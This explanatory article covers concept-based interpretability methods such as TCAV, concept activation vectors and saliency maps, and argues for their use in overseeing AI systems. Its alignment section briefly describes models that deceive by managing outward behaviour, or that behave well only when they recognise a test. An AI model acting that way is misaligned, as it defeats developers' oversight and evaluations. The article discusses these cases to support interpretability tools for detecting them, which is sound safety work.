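# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: TCAV, related methods and their use in AI alignment

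## Why explain a network in terms of concepts

Concept-based explanations describe what happens inside a neural network in terms of properties people can name or show by examples, such as "striped", "female" or "deceptive". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Much of the early research concerned image classifiers. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, the systems behind chat assistants, with the larger aim of helping with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. If people could read a model's internal concepts, they would not have to rely on its outward behaviour alone for oversight, which means checking what the system is doing and why, and correcting it.

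### Activations, logits and gradients

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier's input is the brightness of every pixel in every colour channel, and a language model's is a sequence of numbers that represent pieces of text. The input passes through a stack of layers made of units. Each unit typically takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and then applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The numbers that a layer's units produce for one input are called the layer's activations. They form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right, without anyone specifying what each unit should represent.

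The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The image classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) had 4,096 units in its last hidden layer and 1,000 logits, one for each kind of object.

A toy network small enough to work out by hand receives two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and has one hidden layer of two units. The first unit computes a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), so it responds to a light pixel beside a dark one, a very simple stripe. The second computes a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and responds to overall brightness. The logit for "zebra" is 2a₁ − a₂. With x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the activations are 0.7 and 0.1 and the logit is 1.3.

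The gradient of an output lists how fast the output changes when each number it depends on changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the zebra logit by 0.01, and raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.03, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is (1, −3). The gradient with respect to the activations is (2, −1), which means that more contrast raises the logit and more brightness lowers it. For real networks, software computes all these rates in a single backward pass through the layers.

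Most concept methods treat a network as two parts, divided at a chosen layer. Let f(x) be the activations that input x produces at that layer, and let h be the rest of the network up to one class's logit, so that the logit is h(f(x)). These methods look for something meaningful in f(x), and many then measure how it affects the logit.

### Saliency maps and the question they leave open

Simonyan and his co-authors ranked the pixels of a single image by their influence on a class score, the logit. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the ranking. A deep network's score is highly nonlinear, but near any given image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. So they computed the gradient of the logit with respect to every pixel, took absolute values and kept the largest among the three colour channels.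 They displayed the result as a picture, called a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change would move the score most.

Such maps carry information about where objects are. Combined with a routine for separating foreground from background colours, they located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with an error of 46.4%, even though the network's training data did not mark object positions. The winning entry, which was trained on marked positions, had an error of 29.9%.

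Raw maps tend to be speckled, and later methods smooth them. Grad-CAM, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, uses a late layer whose units form a set of coarse grids, or channels. It averages the gradient over each channel to get that channel's weight, takes the weighted sum of the channels and keeps the positive part. The result is a blurry heat map of the regions that support the class.

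Some saliency maps depend little on the network they are meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), including TCAV's first author, Been Kim, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave the same map for the randomised network as for the trained one, and the map resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. For two other methods, the positive and negative signs in the map became noise, but the outline of a photographed bird survived several rounds of randomisation, so a person judging by eye would have noticed nothing wrong.

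Even if every saliency method passed such tests, explanations in terms of pixels would still be limited. Suppose that a map for a zebra photograph highlights the animal's flank. Those pixels contain the stripes, but also the black-and-white colouring, the texture of the coat and part of the body's outline. The map is equally bright whichever of these raised the score, so it shows that the pixels mattered but not whether the stripes did. In the toy network, the map correctly ranks x₂ above x₁ by three to one, but this is unhelpful because contrast is a property of the two pixels together.

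Kim and colleagues raise two more problems with saliency maps. Each map explains only one picture, so anyone who wants to know how the network recognizes zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. Users also can't choose what a map highlights, so if the ears are brighter in one cat picture than in another, it is hard to tell how much ears matter for classifying a picture as a cat. When Kim and colleagues asked people to judge from saliency maps which of two cues a network relied on more, people were right only slightly more often than chance.

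*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that heat maps over medical scans can highlight surgical staples, pen marks or traces of a particular scanner. The maps rarely distinguish features that drive a prediction from features that merely accompany it in the data. The review warns of an "illusion of interpretability", which is strongest when the map highlights the region a clinician would have looked at anyway.

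One line of work keeps the heat map and tries to identify what the network detected in the highlighted region. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) computes a separate map for each channel in a layer. For a region of one "tabby cat" picture, channels 438 and 495 had the largest shares of the relevance, at 6.1% and 5.4%. The method doesn't name the concepts these channels stand for, so the user has to work them out by inspecting other images that excite the same channels.

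### Two vector spaces and a map between them

Kim and colleagues treat interpretation as translation between two vector spaces. The state of a model lies in Eₘ, whose axes are things like pixel values and activations. People think in Eₕ, whose axes are concepts they understand. An interpretation is a function from Eₘ to Eₕ, and when the function is linear they call it linear interpretability. They do not expect it to be perfect, since it may miss part of what is in the model and no list of human concepts will be complete. In practice, users define a concept by examples. For "curly", a user gathers pictures of curly hair and curly textures, which need not come from the model's training data or match any of its output labels.

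Authors define "concept" differently. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any notion that natural language can describe, and compares concepts to a Rosetta Stone between users and model. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026), a concept is a function that gives each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library, defines concepts as interpretable features "used by the model". The first two definitions leave open whether a property that shows up in the activations affects the output, while the third assumes that it does. It is safer to start from the broader sense of a concept as a property that a person can name or show by examples.

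In the first kind of method, the user chooses a concept and supplies examples with and without it. The method then checks whether the network's activations distinguish the two sets. TCAV is a method of this kind. So are linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to predict whether a property is present. These methods give explanations in the user's own terms, but only for concepts that someone thought to test.

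Other methods use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the activations without any labels. Sparse autoencoders are commonly used for this in language models. A person then looks at the inputs that activate each pattern and names it if possible. Many of these methods also reconstruct the activations from the patterns. Kůr and colleagues point out that the resulting explanation describes the model running on the reconstructed activations, and its predictions may differ from the original model's.

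Developers can also build a model around concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from them, so a user can correct a mistaken concept by hand and see how the answer changes. Developers can label the concepts in advance or, as *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) notes, let the model learn them while it trains on the task.

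### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation in familiar words is easy to believe. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences depend on it.

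Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it is faithful, because anyone able to tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with the explanation than without it is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights when to trust the model, but not how it works.

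The same objection applies to some standard benchmarks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one in which annotators marked the words that could justify a decision, so that researchers could score explanations by their agreement with the marks. On Jacovi and Goldberg's view, such a score measures plausibility, because explanations score well when they match what people think the model should have relied on. They also argue that claims that a model is interpretable by design need testing like any other. They doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and propose assessing degrees of faithfulness for a particular model, task or range of inputs instead. In this scheme, the randomisation experiment of Adebayo and colleagues is a one-sided test, because it can show that a method is unfaithful if it ignores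 the model's weights but cannot show that a method that responds to them is faithful.

### The argument for alignment

The case for using concept explanations in alignment runs through six claims. Take "deceptive" as the concept and a language model as the system.

1. The model represents the concept. Its activations differ in some regular way between cases of deception and cases of honesty.
2. Researchers can find a direction for it, a vector in activation space that points from the honest cases towards the deceptive ones.
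3. The direction means what its label says, and does not track something that happened to go with deception in the examples, such as fiction or a hostile tone.
4. The model uses it. What the model does depends on where its activations lie along that direction.
5. All of this stays true on inputs that nobody tested, and after further training.
6. People can act on the result: they can block an answer, retrain the model or hold back a release, and have good reason to.

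The conclusion that people can oversee AI systems by reading their internal concepts depends on all six claims. No single author sets out the argument in quite this form, and proponents stress different parts of it. In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a Northeastern University researcher, sums up much of the field as "what does it know, and what does it use?" These two questions correspond to the first and fourth claims.

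Near the start of the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues write that interpretability matters for accurate predictions and better engineering, and also "to ensure that ML models reflect our values". They do not say which values, but some of their experiments test whether image classifiers respond to gender and race, which suggests what they had in mind.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a far more ambitious case in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he traces many of the risks of AI to developers' inability to see why their models do what they do. He considers deception the hardest case because a deceptive system would manage its outward behaviour, and he likens questioning the model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Anthropic researchers had by then found more than 30 million features (combinations of units that correspond to human-understandable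 concepts) in one mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei guessed that even a small model might hold a billion or more. In the long run, he wants a "brain scan" that would have a high chance of revealing faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power, with repeat scans to track the treatment. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

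Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) argues that looking inside a model in principle lets people deduce what it would do in situations they cannot test, much as opening a watch that keeps good time can show that it is about to break. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had recognised during some evaluations that it was being tested, and Amodei worried that a model that can do this may behave well only during tests. He reports that Anthropic was by then using interpretability tools to audit new models before release.

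Academic researchers Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument more cautiously in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They also write that it is unclear whether present methods for studying a model's internals are adequate, and they caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

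## Finding a concept's direction from examples

The second claim in the argument for alignment is that researchers can find a direction for a concept in a model's activations. The usual method comes from Kim and colleagues, who call the resulting vector a concept activation vector (CAV). It needs examples of the concept, other examples to compare them with and a simple classifier, and it leaves the model unchanged.

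### Making a CAV

To find a CAV for "striped" in an image classifier, an analyst first collects pictures of striped things. Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with only 30 images, found with a search engine. The analyst also needs a comparison set, usually a random sample of other pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that concept examples are scarce, since a typical concept in Broden, a widely used labelled collection, has about 50. Random pictures are easy to collect, and using more of them makes the CAV vary less from one random sample to the next.

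Next she picks a layer. Networks tend to represent simple concepts such as colours and edges in early layers and more abstract ones closer to the output. She runs both sets of pictures through the network and records the activations at that layer. If the layer's units form grids, she joins all the activations into one long vector, so a layer with 512 channels of 14 by 14 units gives 100,352 numbers per picture.

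She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier has a vector w, with one weight per unit, and a constant b. Training adjusts them until w·a + b is positive for the activations a of striped pictures and negative for the others. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, and moving along w increases the sum fastest. The CAV is w scaled to length one. Most researchers use either a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets, or logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present.

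With 60 pictures and 100,352 units, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, whatever the pictures show. High accuracy on the training pictures is therefore very weak evidence that the classifier has found the concept, and the analyst should test it on pictures not used in training.

Kim and colleagues also checked their CAVs by eye, sorting new pictures by how closely their activations lined up with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" CAV, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because chief executives wear suits and ties. The CAV had picked up whatever distinguished the example pictures, including clothing. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which CAVs for the same concept pointed in quite different directions when they were made from different collections of pictures.

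### Relative CAVs

The comparison set can also show another concept. Kim and colleagues observe that CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. This is unsurprising, because both sets differ from random pictures mainly in showing hair. A relative CAV comes from a classifier trained on brown hair against black hair, so features the two sets share don't help it tell them apart. Similarly, the analyst can compare striped pictures with a combined set of dotted and meshed pictures. Many of the TCAV experiments, including those on zebras, used relative CAVs.

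A relative CAV for stripes indicates only whether an image is more striped than dotted or meshed. Its value for a picture of a clear sky, which has none of these patterns, has no obvious meaning.

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, studied relative CAVs between handwritten digits, such as the vector from "7" to "0". In a separate two- or three-dimensional illustration, the classifier's error measure stayed relatively low even when the CAV was rotated considerably, which suggests that training only loosely determines the direction. Walker instead paired activations from either side of the boundary between two digits and looked for the vector that best aligned with the arrows from one side to the other. In almost all cases, moving along this vector raised the target digit's logit faster than moving along the ordinary CAV. However, the main experiments used one small network, and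 digits are unusually well-defined concepts.

### The best separating direction may not be the concept's

More examples would make the classifier's direction more stable, but the direction might still be wrong. The classifier's weights serve to separate two sets of examples, and a unit unrelated to the concept can help separate them.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the concept's presence raises the first activation by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so the means of the two sets differ by (1, 0). Everything else in the inputs also moves the activations. We can treat this other variation as noise with covariance matrix [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so each activation has variance 1 and the two tend to rise and fall together.

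The difference of the means points along (1, 0). For normally distributed noise, the optimal linear classifier multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8). On its own, the second activation carries no information about the concept, but it shares most of its noise with the first. Taking a₁ − 0.8a₂ therefore cancels much of the noise, reducing its variance from 1 to 0.36, while the means stay 1 apart. If half the inputs show the concept, the classifier sorts about 80% of them correctly, compared with 69% for the first activation alone. However, the classifier's direction is about 39 degrees away from the difference of the means.

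Now suppose the model's output has gradient (1, 2) with respect to these activations. Conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along a CAV, and it equals the dot product of the gradient and the CAV scaled to length one. Along (1, 0), the sensitivity is +1. Along (1, −0.8), which has length 1.28, it is (1 − 1.6)/1.28, or about −0.47. The first CAV therefore suggests that the concept raises the output, and the second suggests that it lowers it. The first conclusion is right about the effect of adding the concept to an input, because that shifts the activations by (1, 0) on average.

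Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the classifier's vector a filter CAV and propose a "pattern" CAV in its place. Researchers who analyse brain scans had already met the same problem with classifier weights. Let A be a table with one row of activations per example, and let t be the list of labels, +1 with the concept and −1 without. With ridge regression, one of several possible linear classifiers, the filter CAV is the vector v that, together with a constant b, minimises

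‖t − Av − b‖ + λ‖v‖,

where ‖·‖ measures the overall size of the errors and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The pattern CAV minimises

‖A − tvᵀ − b‖.

The first formula predicts the label from the activations, and the second predicts the activations from the label. The solution to the second is v = cov(A, t)/σₜ², the covariance of each activation with the label, divided by the label's variance.

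This solution reduces to the difference of the two means because the label has only two values. For each unit, the best prediction of its activation on examples with the concept is its mean over those examples, and likewise for examples without the concept. If the labels are 1 and 0, the slope between the two predictions equals the difference between the means. If they are +1 and −1, every unit's slope is halved, so the vector of slopes still points in the same direction. Noise that is independent of the label averages out, even when it is correlated across units. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a report that computing CAVs from the difference of means was 46.4 times faster on average.

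Filter CAVs also depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 multiplies its mean difference by 1,000 but divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000. Rescaling the activations beforehand helps, but Pahde and colleagues say that practitioners commonly skip this step.

### Tests with concepts inserted on purpose

Nobody knows a concept's true direction in a real network, so Pahde and colleagues inserted known concepts into the images. In a set of skin images, they added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures. This encouraged the network to learn the timestamp as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is irrelevant to the task. In a set of hand X-rays used to estimate children's bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. The third dataset, FunnyBirds, consists of computer-generated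 birds. They defined each of ten classes by one part, such as a particular wing or beak, and chose the other parts at random.

For each picture, they then took the difference between its activations with and without the concept as the true direction. Pattern CAVs lined up better with the true direction than filter CAVs did at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, on all three datasets. Filter CAVs were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, as expected from the two-unit example. The units with the largest entries in the timestamp's pattern CAV responded to the timestamp, while its filter CAV also drew on units that responded to other things.

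The researchers also used FunnyBirds to check TCAV scores, the share of inputs whose conceptual sensitivity is positive. The defining part was the only valid cue, so its score should have been far from 0.5, the value that indicates no consistent influence. In VGG16 and a second network, EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs produced scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while filter CAVs produced scores closer to 0.5. For some wing pictures, noise in the filter CAV gave the sensitivity the wrong sign. In a third network, ResNet18, every kind of CAV produced scores as far from 0.5 as possible. Pattern CAVs also did better in most of the researchers' attempts to remove shortcuts from the models.

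Pahde and colleagues define the true direction as the change in activations caused by inserting the concept. This favours their method somewhat, because the difference of means estimates exactly that change when the two sets of examples are otherwise alike. If all the striped examples are outdoor pictures, the difference of means will include the outdoors too, because that part of the "noise" now depends on the label. So a pattern CAV still needs a well-matched comparison set. The difference of means is the better default for measuring a concept's effect on the output, though Pahde and colleagues recommend filter CAVs for deciding whether a concept is present.

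### Are concepts straight directions?

Both kinds of CAV assume that a single direction can represent the concept whatever the activations are. The general version of this assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), the hypothesis has historically combined two claims in language-model research, that each thing a model represents lies along a one-dimensional line and that the activations are a sum of a small number of these representations at a time. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the hypothesis more exactly for yes-or-no attributes, saying that adding a multiple of the attribute's direction to the model's internal vector for a text raises the probability that the attribute is present.

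A good deal of evidence supports the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Early word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector learned from the words it appears with, already contained directions for meanings. Engels and colleagues list directions found later, including ones for positions on an Othello board, latitude and longitude, and people's years of birth and death. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes a "truth direction" with which a simple linear probe separated true from false statements across diverse topics and datasets. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) adds a theoretical argument, proving that in a simplified model of text generated from hidden concepts, learning to predict the next word leads to linear representations. The result does not depend on a particular architecture,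 but real text may not fit the simplified model.

According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is also a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The lattice paper notes that one can transform a language model's final vectors and adjust its output weights to compensate, without changing any of its probabilities. So the model's behaviour alone doesn't determine the angle between two concept directions, or even which directions count as perpendicular.

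Days of the week are the best-known counterexample. Engels and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Mistral 7B, used existing ones for the smaller GPT-2, and grouped the learned directions that pointed in similar ways. In both models, some groups contained the days of the week and the months of the year, arranged in order around a circle. The researchers treated a circle as one concept, rather than two plotted together, only if no rotation or shift could split it into two independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles to calculate, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another.

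A CAV for "Monday" still exists in this case, since a straight line can separate one point from the other six, but a CAV for "later in the week" would not work, because Monday follows Sunday and a straight line never returns to its starting point. Engels and colleagues still count the circles as linear in a weaker sense, because each lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions, but they reject the claim that one dimension is always enough.

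They had also suggested that positions between two days might stand for times of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, by shifting activations at an early layer along a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. The model's behaviour changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Moving halfway from one day to the next changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Time of day had something like a straight direction of its own, a "late–early" direction outside the circle's plane, and a shift of the same size along it changed the predicted time by between one and two hours.

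When a sentence was evenly balanced between two days, the activations usually stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, so the stretches between days did not represent uncertainty either. This looks more like seven directions, with confidence as the distance from the centre, than a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are discrete, and that a concept such as colour might behave differently.

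They also gathered web excerpts that ended with a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. The text before the day mostly shifted all seven representations together. Once they subtracted this common shift, the spread within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Matched examples, which differ only in the concept, remove this kind of variation before the CAV is computed.

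### Regions and local gradients

Some methods drop the assumption of a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses the example of a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its final layer needs activations in which a flat boundary separates any two classes, but training doesn't require a flat boundary between striped and plain animals. For example, tigers could be at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A line can separate any one class from the rest, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference of means gives no direction either, because both sets have a mean of (0, 0).

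Crabbé and van der Schaar assume only that examples with the concept and examples without it form separate clusters. A function called a kernel measures how close two activations are. The concept's density at a point is the point's average closeness to the examples with the concept minus its average closeness to those without. If closeness is exp(−d²), where d is the distance, the density is about 0.48 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.48 at the other two. In practice, a support vector machine with such a kernel finds the boundary of the concept's region. The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside that region.

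On handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, these regions identified concepts more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in later layers. TCAR scores also correlated more strongly than TCAV scores with the share of each class that people had labeled as showing the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. For example, TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows, contrary to the labels.

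This comparison is less damaging to TCAV than it seems, because TCAV and the human labels measure different things. The labels, like TCAR, measure how often a concept occurs in a class, whereas TCAV measures whether the concept pushes the output up. A concept can be present in every picture of a class without the model using it. Some concepts also didn't need a curved boundary. In a network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar used linear classifiers to detect five grades of the disease with 90% to 100% accuracy, although the grades were not among the network's inputs.

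Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the question about the output but let the direction vary from input to input. They train a function g that predicts the concept's value from the activations, usually by fine-tuning a copy of the model. If h is the rest of the network up to the logit, the concept gradient at one input is

(∇g · ∇h) / ‖∇g‖².

The concept gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in the concept when the activations move in the direction that changes the concept fastest. If g is linear, ∇g is the same everywhere and the concept gradient has the same sign as the ordinary conceptual sensitivity. In the animal example, the product a₁a₂ works as a concept function, since it is 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones. Its gradient is (1, 1) at the tiger corner and (−1, −1) at the zebra corner. If the output again has gradient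 (1, 2), the concept gradient is 1.5 for tigers and −1.5 for zebras, a difference that no single CAV could produce.

Dividing by ‖∇g‖² instead of ‖∇g‖, as ordinary CAVs do, can change how concepts are ranked. Bai and colleagues construct a network in which one concept has ten times the effect of another, but dividing by ‖∇g‖ ranks the weaker concept first because of how the layer is scaled. They say the choice of divisor rarely makes much difference in trained networks. It doesn't affect TCAV scores, which depend only on the signs of the directional derivatives.

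They scored both methods by recall@30, the share of the relevant concepts that appear among the 30 ranked highest. The best result for concept gradients was 6% higher than the best for CAVs, and the average over layers was 30% higher, so much of the advantage came from being less sensitive to the choice of layer. However, g may predict the concept from information that the model ignores. To limit this risk, Bai and colleagues unfreeze the copy's layers one at a time, starting from the output, and stop when predictions of the concept no longer improve. A concept gradient gives a different direction at each input and a region gives no direction, so neither provides a single vector to add to the activations for every input.

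## Computing and testing the TCAV score

A CAV gives a concept's direction in a layer, but the model may not use that direction. To test whether the output depends on the concept, Kim and colleagues check whether a small step along the CAV would raise a class's logit. They do this for every input of the class, and the TCAV score is the share of inputs for which the logit would rise. The score is evidence for the fourth claim in the argument for alignment, that the model uses the concept, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the concept and observes the output.

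### Conceptual sensitivity

Let v be a CAV of length one and f(x) the activations for an input x. A step of size ε along v changes the first activation by εv₁, the second by εv₂, and so on. If the step is small, each change moves the logit by its own size times the matching entry of the gradient, and these effects add up. Dividing their sum by ε gives the conceptual sensitivity:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

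In the toy network with two pixels, the zebra logit was 2a₁ − a₂, where a₁ responds to contrast and a₂ to brightness. Suppose the striped examples were brighter than the comparison pictures, so that the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. A picture with activations 0.7 and 0.1 has a logit of 1.30. A step of 0.01 along the CAV changes the activations to 0.708 and 0.106 and raises the logit to 1.31, an increase equal to the step size times the sensitivity. If the CAV were (1, 0), the direction of contrast alone, the sensitivity would be 2.

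A derivative measures only the effect of a very small change, so it can miss a concept's influence. Suppose a logit rises one for one with the amount of striping until that amount reaches 1, then stays level. A picture with a striping of 3 has a sensitivity of zero, although removing its stripes would lower the logit by 1.

Sensitivity is also computed for one logit at a time. In a network that chooses between "zebra" and "tiger", if stripes raise the zebra logit by 1 and the tiger logit by 2, the sensitivity for zebras is positive, but the probability of "zebra" goes down.

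### From sensitivities to a score

If X is the set of inputs that carry a class's label, the TCAV score is

TCAV = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

Suppose a class has five inputs, and their sensitivities to one concept are 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.02 and −0.05. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8, and the mean sensitivity is 0.23. For a second concept, the same inputs have sensitivities 4.0, 3.5, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.02. The score is 0.4, but the mean is 1.49, more than six times the first concept's mean.

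The score therefore measures how consistent the sign is, not how large the effect is. Ranking concepts by score would put the first above the second, even though the second has a far greater effect on the logit wherever its effect is more than negligible. Wenkmann and Garreau, like many others, read a low score as a sign of a strong negative effect, but the second concept scores below one half because three of its sensitivities are close to zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one. A concept with no effect on any input would therefore score 0, as if it always opposed the class.

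Kim and colleagues note that one could use the sizes of the sensitivities instead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) does this with a "magnitude" score, which is the mean sensitivity over the inputs that the model assigns to the class. However, this mean depends on the scale of the logits. If one network's logits are ten times as large as another's, its mean sensitivities are ten times as large too, so comparing them doesn't show which network relies more on the concept. The ordinary score doesn't depend on this scale. Both scores come from the same gradients, so an analyst can report both with almost no extra computation. A large gap between them, as in the second example, is a reason to look at the individual inputs.

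The score also depends on which inputs are used. Kim and colleagues use all inputs with the class's label, including those the model misclassifies, whereas the magnitude score uses only those the model assigns to the class. In one experiment, Pahde and colleagues use the inputs that show the concept. These choices can give different results if a class contains many pictures without stripes.

### When the rest of the network is linear

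The toy network's zebra logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is (2, −1) for every picture. The sensitivity to a given CAV is therefore also the same for every picture, and the score must be 0 or 1.

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem. If the rest of the network has the form h(a) = w·a + b, then its gradient is w everywhere, so every input has the same sensitivity, w·v, and the score is 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise. This is common. Image networks such as ResNet, Inception and DenseNet end by averaging each channel over its grid and then computing the logits with a single linear layer, so every CAV made from the averaged activations gives a score of 0 or 1.

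An average over several runs can still lie between 0 and 1. Aslam and colleagues trained networks to tell blond hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities. About 99.35% of the people with blond hair in this collection wear no necktie, so a network could learn to treat a necktie as a sign that the hair isn't blond. They made 30 CAVs for "necktie" with a support vector machine. At the last block of Inception V3, which is followed only by averaging and the linear layer, the scores for non-blond hair had a mean of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen scores of 0 give exactly these figures. The mean therefore shows that about half the CAVs pointed one way and half the other, not that neckties raised the logit for about half the people.

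One step later, after averaging had left the classifier far fewer activations to fit, all 30 runs gave a score of 1. CAVs computed from the difference of means gave a score of 1 in every run, both before and after the averaging. The researchers expected a score of 1 from the data, but nobody checked separately whether the network had learned to use neckties.

Aslam and colleagues propose using the score at this last stage in place of the scores at the few layers before it, to save computation. They measure agreement between two layers as one minus the difference between their scores, averaged over concepts. Up to four layers back, agreement was mostly above 0.75, but for stripes and several animals in ResNet-50 it had fallen to 0.35 by the fourth layer back. The last-stage score is 0 or 1, so it cannot show that a concept helps with some members of a class and not with others, which is what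 made counting inputs worthwhile.

### The significance test

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV and hence a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, drawing a new random comparison set, retraining the classifier and computing a new score each time. They argue that a concept relevant to the model should produce consistent scores.

They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the true mean score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a random direction. The test statistic is the difference between the observed mean and 0.5, divided by the standard error (the standard deviation of the scores over the square root of the number of runs). To limit false positives, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With two hypotheses and the usual threshold of 0.05, the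 p-value must be below 0.025.

The test makes it unlikely that a result depends on the luck of one comparison set, but it doesn't establish that the result is important. With enough runs, any mean score other than exactly 0.5 will pass. Suppose 500 runs have a mean score of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The test statistic is 0.03 / (0.2/√500), or about 3.4, and the p-value is about 0.001. The concept passes easily, although it raises the logit for only slightly more than half the inputs.

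A correction for two hypotheses is also too small for the way people use the method. An analyst who tests 20 concepts at 10 layers runs 200 tests. At a threshold of 0.025, about five would pass by chance even if none of the concepts had any influence.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison set changes from run to run while the concept examples stay the same. A "concept" made of 30 randomly chosen pictures might happen to include more grass than usual. All 500 comparison sets would contain less grass on average, so all 500 CAVs would point partly towards grass. The scores for a class such as cows could then be well above 0.5 in run after run, and a meaningless concept would pass. A stricter test would vary the concept examples too, or compare the scores with those of many random "concepts".

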